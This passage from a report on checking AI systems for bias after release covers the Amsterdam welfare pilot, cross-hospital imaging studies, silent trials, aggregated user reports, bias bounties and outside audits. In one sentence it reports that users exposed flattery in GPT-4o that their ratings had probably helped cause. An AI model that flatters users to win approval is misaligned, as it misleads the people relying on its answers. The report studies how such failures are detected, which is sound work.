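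Lower base rates of investigation-worthy applications don't explain the pilot's result either. The city's measure was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not investigation-worthy. In the published figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy. To equalise the city's measure, the reweighted model must therefore have had a false positive rate about a third higher for non-Dutch applicants. If few applications in either group were investigation-worthy during the pilot, that higher rate should have produced more wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot found fewer.

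Other explanations are possible. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. City staff decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgment would also look like a change in the model.

Some of the change may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. With 800 people of each sex, the plausible range for the gap would be −0.5 to 6.6 percentage points, so the sexes might not have differed at all. If the model instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be a gap of 6.6 points, with a range of about 2 to 11, and chance would be a poor explanation. Lighthouse Reports has put the city's counts for eight demographic comparisons online, so anyone can run this test on the real figures.

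Accounts of the pilot also conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old procedure, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall pattern was the same and Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering, but small differences between versions of the model deserve little weight.

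### From one hospital to another

Researchers need more than one model in one city to learn how often fairness fails to last. In medical imaging, they can train thousands of models on one hospital's images and test them on another's.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere too. The researchers checked whether fairness followed the same pattern in 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a characteristic such as age or sex. In five, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, a small gap in Boston was only weakly associated with a small gap elsewhere.

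In the other eight combinations, fairness in Boston was a better guide to fairness elsewhere. For age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation was almost perfect, at 0.98. So a model's fairness sometimes carries over to a new site, but a hospital that buys a model can't assume that it will.

One example shows how a gap appears. The researchers trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with nothing wrong. A false positive here is dangerous, because it means calling an ill patient healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men were 0.1 percentage points apart. When the researchers tried the model on the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. In general:

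gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change for one group − change for the other)

A developer can shrink the first term by fixing the model at the site where it was developed. The term in brackets depends on the new site, and Yang and colleagues found that it mattered in every setting they analysed this way.

Schrouff and colleagues had earlier found a much larger increase. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs of US patients, and counted its answer as correct if the true condition was among its top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US cases and 12.86 points on cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions, and their photographs also differed. For example, among older women with one common type of skin growth, the typical case had five images instead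 of three.

This can also happen within a single hospital. The same researchers trained a second model, using records from a hospital's general intensive-care units, to predict which patients would stay more than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, both in those units and in the hospital's cardiac units. The researchers corrected the predictions using patients from the general units, which cut the gap there to 0.8 points. A developer who saw only that result would have reported that the correction had worked, but in the cardiac units it widened the gap to 11.4 points.

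More recent work confirms that models lose accuracy at new sites, but much of it doesn't compare groups. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at outside sites, though most still detected over 85% of true cases. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) says that keeping a model fair as the data change is a fundamental challenge, and that evaluations of large, adaptable imaging models have often not measured fairness explicitly.

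Buyers can't always tell from the vendor's evidence how a product performs for each group. In June 2026, Osaka Metropolitan University announced a review of whether studies of commercial radiology products report results by demographic group. The review's lead author, Shannon Walston, described a "systemic problem" and called for more thorough reporting.

### Testing where the system will work

A hospital can test the model on its own labelled cases before using it, which is called local validation. This catches a change in the mix of patients or in the link between images and disease if the hospital has enough cases, often hundreds from each group.

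Far fewer cases may be enough to improve the model overall. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) describes software that adapted imaging models to new sites with 12 to 20 labelled cases, depending on the task. With 20 cases, the overlap between one model's outlines of the heart on scans and the correct outlines rose from 0.04 to 0.63 out of 1. But 20 cases might include only one or two patients from a minority group, or none. The adapted model could be better for most patients and worse for that group, and developers couldn't tell from those 20 cases.

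In a silent trial, staff run the model on new cases as they arrive but hide its output from the people making decisions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) did this with a model that uses ultrasound to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in the original test to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

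The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was a difference in file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them brought the AUC back to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where it scored above 0.9.

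The faulty version harmed no patients, because no doctor had seen its predictions. The trial was less informative about groups. The final model found every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six. The paper gives the plausible range as 100% to 100%, yet even if the six were independent cases, a model that misses 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls would find all six about one time in twenty.

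A larger silent trial, described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, ran for six months and covered 1,052 admissions at a children's hospital. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* places checks for bias between groups at this stage because the cases reflect real use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that silent evaluation can be an important step between laboratory tests and live use but is not yet standardised.

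Amsterdam's first test resembled a silent trial, since the reinvestigations had no consequences for applicants. But Kwong and colleagues tested their corrected model on new patients before any doctor used it, whereas Amsterdam seems to have first tried its corrected model on new applicants in the live pilot. A second silent run might have revealed the reversal without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. The city would also have had to investigate some unflagged applicants at random to learn whom the model missed.

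Nobody acts on a system's output during a silent trial, so the trial can't reveal problems that arise when people do. It won't show a feedback loop in welfare investigations, or whether doctors trust the model more for some patients than for others. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly notes that a silent trial can't directly measure workload or reporting times. Finding these effects requires a limited live trial and continued measurement. A later update to the model can also make the results of even a good trial out of date.

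### Training a model to withstand a shift

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that a model will stay fair at a new site, but only for particular kinds of changes between sites. Schrouff and colleagues note that correcting a model at the original site provably carries over mostly when only the demographic mix changes. Another method keeps only inputs whose relationship to the outcome should stay stable. In the researchers' intensive-care example, so much had changed that this method would have left no usable inputs.

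One proposal is to find out what has changed before choosing a method for handling it. With a small sample from the new site, a developer can compare patients' ages at both sites, then check whether diseases are equally common among patients of the same age and sex, and then whether images look alike among similar patients with the same disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, likewise matches each family of methods to the type of shift it can handle. But comparisons based on a small sample may miss a real change, so finding no difference doesn't prove that fairness will carry over to the new site.

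Yang and colleagues studied how to choose a model when the developer has no data from the new site, as is often the case. Medical imaging models can often infer a patient's age, sex or race from the image, and may use that information as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Among models with adequate accuracy, those that encoded the least information about these characteristics had smaller gaps between groups at new sites, on average, than those with the smallest gaps at the original site. Of the six training methods compared, one that removes this information did best. These results are averages over 42 settings, so they can guide a developer's choice but can't guarantee the result at any one hospital. Removing the information can also be a mistake where it matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer.

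A developer can also simulate likely changes. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes a program that alters images, for example by changing the lighting, to find a model's weaknesses, and then recommends training on similarly altered images. This training recovered some of the accuracy that models had lost when the hospital, equipment or patient population changed. The method prepares a model only for changes that someone thought to simulate, and few people would have simulated a switch from JPEG to PNG.

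## What can reports from users and affected people reveal?

One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches". In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use this case to show how people who use a system every day can notice problems that its developers miss. They collected 15 cases in which people discovered or investigated harmful behaviour during everyday use, a practice they call everyday algorithm auditing.

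Users often know something the developer doesn't. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned a Persian word for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find this in advance, a tester would have had to read Persian and try that word with those countries. Other users can compare their results with someone else's. One entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. One couple's figures can't establish the cause, but few testers would have had both sets to compare.

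People also use systems in ways that developers didn't plan for, and those habits change over time. Hiring many testers only partly solves this problem, because they work through set tasks and may not resemble the real users. Some of the people who discover failures during everyday use are experts. The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products, for example, began when software failed to detect the researcher Joy Buolamwini's face while she was working on another project.

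### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically for previews. A model estimated how likely people were to look at each point in the picture, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020, a researcher posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face the video software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview showed only the researcher, who had lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Thousands of people joined in the testing. Someone put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When others suggested that the model was responding to his red tie, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also tested backgrounds, cartoon characters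 and dogs.

Twitter had already tested the model for bias and found none. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes 200 comparisons for each pair of demographic categories, which is too few to reliably detect a modest preference. If a model picks white faces 54% of the time, a test with 200 comparisons has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the preference.

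After the complaints, Twitter's researchers ran a larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) joined photographs of celebrities in pairs and recorded which person the model favoured, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. When the pair was a white woman and a Black man, it favoured the woman 63.5% of the time.

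So the users had found a real disparity, but their examples couldn't show its size and could also mislead. One user had run a more careful experiment with 92 pairs of faces on plain white backgrounds, in which the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, but they call this explanation speculative.

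Another complaint was that the software cropped out women's heads and focused on their bodies. The researchers checked 100 photographs of each sex and found at most three per sex in which the crop missed the head, usually because it centered on something like the number on a sports shirt. The sample was small, and they don't treat the result as conclusive.

Twitter could act without settling every explanation. In May 2021 it began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* concludes that people are best placed to decide how to crop an image. Yee and colleagues had recommended something similar, partly because even with equal cropping rates, users would have no say in how they are presented in a picture.

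### Four things to do with a report

The cropping complaints worked because thousands of people could see and build on one another's posts. Organisations can also collect reports in more deliberate ways, which serve different purposes.

| Method | What people submit | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | An account of their own case | Someone reviews that case |
| Incident database | An event, often from the news, involving any AI system | Editors classify it and publish it |
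| Bias bounty | A flaw that they went looking for | Judges or software check it, and the organiser may pay a reward |
| Aggregated individual reporting | An experience with one particular system | An administrator looks for patterns across reports and acts on them |

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may get a borrower an answer, but the procedure doesn't include checking whether similar borrowers keep having the same problem. Academics have found such patterns by analysing the complaints together.

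Incident databases cover so many systems that nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. One entry in the AI Incident Database, for example, concerns police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. It is a useful record of how an agency misused a system, but it doesn't describe any particular error by the software.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes the last method in the table, in which people affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system. Certain results then lead the administrator to act, for example by restoring an earlier version or starting an investigation.

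A hospital might collect reports from doctors about software that writes up appointments. One report of a wrong dose may reflect an isolated mistake. If the reports together show that the software often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the vendor. Combining reports can also help the people who send them. Participants in a study of user auditing were sometimes unsure whether a system's behaviour counted as harmful when they didn't know what others had experienced.

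The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can repair the system directly but may prefer to ignore what it learns. An outsider is freer to publish but has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their main working example is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines.

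### Testing each group as reports arrive

If women over 60 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but send half of the reports of unfair rejection, they are over-represented among the reports by a factor of five. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this comparison. Whoever runs the test chooses a threshold, such as a factor of two, and the test flags a group when there is strong evidence that its over-representation exceeds that threshold.

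Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator wants to act as soon as the evidence is good enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would produce too many false alarms, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. One of the tests in the 2025 paper uses imaginary bets to avoid this problem.

With a threshold of 2, the test bets against the claim that women over 60 send at most 20% of the reports. It starts with a pot of 1. In a simplified version with a fixed stake, each report from the group multiplies the pot by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group really sends 20% of the reports, the bet is fair:

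0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

In a fair bet, the pot has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, however long the betting continues. The administrator can therefore check the pot after every report and raise an alarm when it reaches 10 times its starting value, with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm.

With 29 groups to test, Dai and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, so each group's pot must reach 29 × 10 = 290. This penalty is less severe than it sounds because a winning pot grows by multiplication. If women over 60 send half the reports, their pot typically grows by 20% with each report.

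| Groups tested | Size the pot must reach | Reports typically needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 29 | 290 | 31 |
| 115 | 1,150 | 39 |

The real method adjusts its stake after every report. The researchers also tried two simpler tests that count each group's reports and raise an alarm when the count passes a limit. The strict test controls false alarms at any number of reports. The approximate test has a lower limit, so it raises alarms sooner, but it is guaranteed to control false alarms only when there are many reports.

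### From over-reporting to harm

A group can send more than its share of reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are more likely to report it. To separate these causes, Dai and colleagues use the relative risk, which is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate for the whole population. They also need the number of reports per harmed person in the group compared with the average, here called relative reporting.

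A group's reports per person equal its rate of harm multiplied by its reports per harmed person. Dividing by the same figures for the whole population gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

relative risk = over-representation / relative reporting

If the group is over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75 and its relative reporting is at most 1.25, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. This means its members experience harm at least 40% more often than average.

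Suppose a bank treats 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants unfairly and receives 200 reports, or 20 for every 100 people harmed. A group of 1,000 applicants sends 35 of those reports. The group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 17.5% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If the group sends at most 25 reports for every 100 members harmed, then at least 140 of its members were harmed. That is a rate of at least 14%, compared with 10% overall.

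The test's weak point is the 1.25, which the reports can't confirm. If the group sends 40 reports for every 100 harmed members, its 35 reports imply only about 88 harmed people, and it is harmed slightly less than average. It is just as easy to miss a group that is harmed more than average. If a group suffers twice the average harm but its harmed members are half as likely to report it, the group will send its expected share of reports and the test will not flag it.

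### Vaccines and mortgages

The researchers first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed the reports into the tests in the order they had arrived in 2021. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 before any other group.

| Test | Threshold 2 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 3 |
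|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Strict count | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |

The tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 to 612 reports. The delay was partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

This is impressive for so few reports, and later medical studies also found that young men were most at risk. But the researchers knew to look at myocarditis, which doctors had already raised in published case reports. The experiment therefore shows how quickly reports can reveal who is affected by a suspected side effect. Finding an unsuspected one among thousands of possible symptoms would be harder. The researchers also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying separate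 figures for age and sex.

The second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A rejection counted as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The applications and rejections were real, but nobody had collected reports about them, so the researchers simulated who would complain. The table gives average results for the betting test.

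| Who is most likely to report | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.2 | Relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.8 | Relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test tended to find a group with a high rate of harm even when the people with the weakest grounds for complaint reported most. This was better than the formula guaranteed. In the last row, some group's relative reporting was as high as 2.7, so an over-representation of 1.8 would guarantee only a relative risk of at least 0.67.

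The faster test was less dependable. With a threshold of 1.6 and the same pattern of reporting, the approximate count raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. Raising the threshold slightly could also delay an alarm for a very long time. At 1.8, the strict count raised no alarm within 40,000 reports when financially healthy applicants reported most.

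A high relative risk in this trial doesn't prove discrimination. The researchers counted healthy-ratio rejections as a share of all of a group's applicants, so a group with more financially healthy applicants could have a higher figure even if lenders treated everyone alike. A high figure is still a good reason to check the files, but there may be an innocent explanation.

### Bounties that repair the model

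Developers can use a bias bounty to pay people to look for problems, rather than wait for people to report the ones they run into. In the summer of 2021, Twitter gave outsiders the code behind its cropping model and, as Tech Brew (2021) reported, awarded $7,000 in prizes to those who identified harms.

Twitter's own studies had concentrated on race and sex, but the entrants also tested for other biases. The winner showed that the model gave higher scores to faces altered to look slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found problems with how it treated older people, people with disabilities and Arabic writing, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment's openness but described it as falling far short of addressing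 the harms. Twitter also took little commercial risk, because it had already begun to abandon automatic cropping.

Human judges read the entries in that contest, which would be slow for a permanent scheme. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty that software can judge and that also repairs the model. Each entrant submits a rule that identifies a group, along with a new model that works better for that group. The new model shows that improvement is possible. Without it, an entrant could claim a reward for pointing out that a face-recognition system performs poorly on blurred photographs, even if no system could read them.

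The software checks the entry on held-out data. If the group makes up 5% of people and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%, overall error falls by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points. If the gain is above a set minimum, the organiser accepts the repair, and the system then uses the new model for members of that group and the old one for everyone else. Overall error can't fall below zero, so the number of repairs is limited. With a minimum gain of 0.1 points, a model that starts with 28% error can receive at most 280. If rewards are proportional to the gain, the organiser also knows in advance the most it could have to pay.

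Because groups overlap, a repair for one group can undo part of a repair for another. If one entrant improves the model for women and another later improves it for people over 60, the second repair might make results worse for older women. The software therefore checks whether any earlier version did better for women. If one did, the software uses that version for women again, then rechecks the other groups. Once the organiser has accepted a repair for a group, later repairs can't raise that group's error by more than a small statistical margin.

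Entrants might also keep submitting guesses until one happens to work on the held-out cases. The software limits this by reporting only whether it accepted each entry. The number of held-out cases needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, using US census data. One of the best teams made 15 repairs and cut the error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two repairs, which gave men and women a new model each, brought it down to 17.0%. The other 13 cut the overall error by only about 0.3 points, but some helped particular groups much more. For people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business, a group few developers would have thought to list, the error fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Students could see their results on the held-out data, so some gains in very small groups may be due to chance.

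Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation alone, which supports inviting people to take part. But if a bounty requires a minimum overall gain, it can exclude repairs that help small groups. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and its error rate falls from 60% to 10%, the overall error rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so the repair would not qualify for a bounty with a minimum of 0.1 points. Using a different model for each sex may also be unlawful in hiring or lending.

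Entrants can't reduce a group's error if the developer collected no records from that group or left out the facts that matter most for it. A group whose error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it is at least a good candidate for new data collection.

### Harms that don't produce reports

People can report only what they notice. Twitter users could see a bad crop and post it beside the original. A job applicant sees only their own rejection, not the hundreds of others that would reveal a pattern, and may not know that software was involved. Patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over for extra care would have had even less to notice, because nothing visible happened to them.

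Pooling people's data can reveal some of these harms. A tool called FairFare collects pay records from ride-hailing drivers so they can check a suspicion that no driver could prove alone. Mozilla pooled data from YouTube users through a browser extension and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. Both projects still depended on people who knew about them and chose to join.

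People also vary in how willing they are to report problems. Dai and colleagues note that studies of existing schemes have found that different groups report different problems at different rates. A scheme that works only in English, or asks people to complain to the agency that pays their benefits, will probably receive fewer reports from some of the people harmed most. An administrator can investigate a random sample of people who didn't report to estimate directly what the scheme is missing, though this costs more than waiting for complaints.

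Public attention is an even less reliable guide. Twitter users had complained in January 2019 that the same cropping software cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men, but hardly anyone joined in and little happened. Shen and colleagues offer several possible reasons why complaints in 2020 drew more attention, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement that year, but leave the question open.

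They also compare two disputes about online ratings. Small business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. The accusation got wide publicity and led to many lawsuits, which failed for lack of evidence. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel given the worst mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but the site gave them no way to talk to one another and the story attracted little notice. Booking.com did eventually change its scoring. Users also exposed the flattery in GPT-4o, which their own ratings had probably helped cause. It helped that the examples were funny or shocking enough to share. People would be less likely to share examples of a fault that gives slightly wrong advice to a few hundred people with a rare disease.

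A formal scheme doesn't depend on popularity, but people can try to manipulate it, as angry customers already do when they flood shops and films with bad reviews. A sensitive test makes manipulation easier, because if 34 genuine reports can trigger an alarm, a few dozen false ones might too. The basic version of the test also treats reports as independent, which they aren't if a campaign group asks its members to write in. Checking that each person used the system would help, but it would discourage people who want to stay anonymous.

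Small groups wait longer for an alarm even when everybody reports honestly. The women over 60 in the earlier example were 10% of applicants and sent half the reports, and an alarm took about 31 reports. A group that is 1% of applicants and sends 5% of the reports is over-represented by the same factor of five, but the same simplified bet would typically need about 380 reports. If the bank receives ten reports a week, the larger group waits about three weeks and the smaller one about nine months.

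### Is the public doing the developer's testing?

Relying on reports means someone has to suffer the failure first. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that when audits happen after release, fixing a problem can take a long time and harm may spread in the meantime. The people harmed may never have agreed to take the risk. A benefit claimant can't switch to a different welfare office the way someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it.

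Developers can avoid exposing everyone at once by using a staged release, in which they give a system to a small share of users, watch what happens and then widen access. How much this helps depends on what they do during the first stage. Suppose a system handles a million cases a day and harms someone in one out of every 10,000. Suppose also that the developer needs 30 reports to recognise the problem and then two days to fix it.

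| | Full release | Release to 1% | Release to 1%, with active follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed each day | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of harmed people who report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Days until 30 reports | 3 | 300 | 60 |
| People harmed by then | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| People harmed during the repair | 200 | 2 | 2 |

A smaller release doesn't by itself reduce the number of people harmed before the developer has enough reports, because it still takes 300 injuries to produce 30 reports, only more slowly. A developer who stopped waiting after a month would have about three reports and would probably widen the release. A smaller release protects many more people if the developer asks users what went wrong instead of waiting to hear from them. It also limits the harm while engineers work on a repair, which matters most for common or severe failures that the developer can detect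 from a few reports.

What the developer learns also depends on who the early users are. If they are volunteers who speak English and like new technology, the developer will learn little about anyone else. Even choosing a random 1% of users gives small groups little protection. In the example, a group that makes up 1% of users would account for only 100 cases a day in the first stage. At the same rate of harm, one of its members would be harmed about every hundred days.

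Staged release is therefore a reasonable way to handle failures that nobody could have found beforehand, provided the early users know they are helping to test the system and can get mistakes corrected. It does not justify skipping a test that could have found the problem, such as the bias check that Rotterdam never ran on its welfare fraud model.

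## What can outside audits and continued monitoring establish?

User reports come in only after a system has failed someone, but outside auditors can go looking for failures. In Gender Shades, the best-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three companies' software for guessing gender from photographs, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

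Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit hadn't covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

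All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon's product, which that audit did not cover, misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women, about the same share as IBM's and Face++'s products did before the audit. This suggests that publicly naming companies pushed them to fix the problem.

It was not a controlled experiment, though. The named companies may already have been improving their products, and nobody knows whether Amazon and Kairos were improving too, because the researchers tested them only once. The named companies also knew what the test looked like, and a product tuned to official portraits of politicians might improve less on ordinary snapshots.

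### Auditing voices and voting advice

More recent audits use the same approach on models that accept speech. *Voice-Induced open-ended Bias Evaluation*, or *VIBE* (2026), used recordings of people with different accents reading the same paragraph, then repeated the test with other accents and more varied sentences. The models ranked similarly for accent bias in both tests (a correlation of 0.76), so the ranking probably did not depend on one particular set of recordings. However, the second set had only 24 speakers. In the second test, the models showed the most bias when giving advice.

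An auditor can easily choose a measure that misses accent bias. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88% of comparisons between accents were tied on respectfulness, but the answers differed in helpfulness. The model LFM2-Audio scored 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for Eastern European speakers than for southern British ones, while the largest difference for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. The evidence is mixed, because when an AI judge picked the best and worst answers in each set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

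Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong roughly one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

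Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. NPR's original story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), also reports the nonprofit's answer that its results on the web interface were comparable.

The objection is reasonable and not new. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), written by researchers who ran an earlier election test, says that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions. Auditors use these interfaces because a program can send thousands of questions through them. Other companies also build products on them, so a fault that appears only there can still reach voters.

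Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day would settle most of the dispute. If Claude's error rate were 33% on one interface and 20% on the other, detecting the difference would take about 180 questions on each, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing groups. But even the web version may not give everyone the same answer. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this by an MIT team, which said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

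Checking the answers also takes a lot of work. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models, points out that election rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An auditor who marks answers against last year's rules will mark some of them incorrectly.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor who can use only a chatbot's public interface can estimate how often it answers a chosen list of questions wrongly, but not how often people ask those questions. The company can estimate that from users' conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting.

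Researchers call query-only access "black-box" access. "White-box" access is full access to the model, including its internal settings, and "grey-box" access lies in between. Auditors may also get records of past decisions or documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

| What the auditor gets | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | Whether changing a name or voice changes the answer, and the error rate on chosen questions | How often real users meet the errors |
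| Totals for each group | Gaps between those groups | Gaps in subgroups that nobody counted |
| Individual records with decisions and outcomes | Gaps for any recorded group, with their uncertainty | What happened to people missing from the records |
| The model, its training data and its documents | Possible causes, and whether a repair works | How people will respond to the system in use |

Counts of correct and incorrect decisions by group can be enough for an outside audit to expose a serious problem. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. The institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

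Some auditors have neither case records nor a way to query the model. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net was in this position in 2023, so it rebuilt the French family allowance fund's fraud model and tested it on invented typical claimants. Such a test can show how the model treats a certain kind of person, but not how many such people there are.

### How restricted data distorts an audit

Organisations often protect privacy by giving auditors fewer records, removing details or sharing artificial data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated these restrictions to test their effect on audits. They trained one model to predict reoffending from the records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage from 221,702 census records in New York. They measured the gap between racial groups using a full audit dataset and restricted versions of it.

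The table shows the share of estimates that fell within the 95% range from the full dataset, averaged over four cases. Each model appears twice, once with its real, fairly small racial gap and once with a large gap the researchers created by reassigning people's recorded race.

| Data the auditor received | Estimates within the original range |
|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 68% |
| All records, with 1% of the disadvantaged group's values missing from the five most important inputs | 72% |
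| The same, with 5% missing | about 32% |
| Synthetic records | under 4% |

An estimate outside the range can still lead to the right conclusion, because a large gap may still look large. Conclusions about small gaps are more likely to be wrong. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did a quarter of samples of 500.

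If an auditor queries a model without one of its most important inputs, a large gap between groups can appear much smaller than it is. The auditor can count missing values in a column but needs a list of the model's inputs to tell that a whole column is absent.

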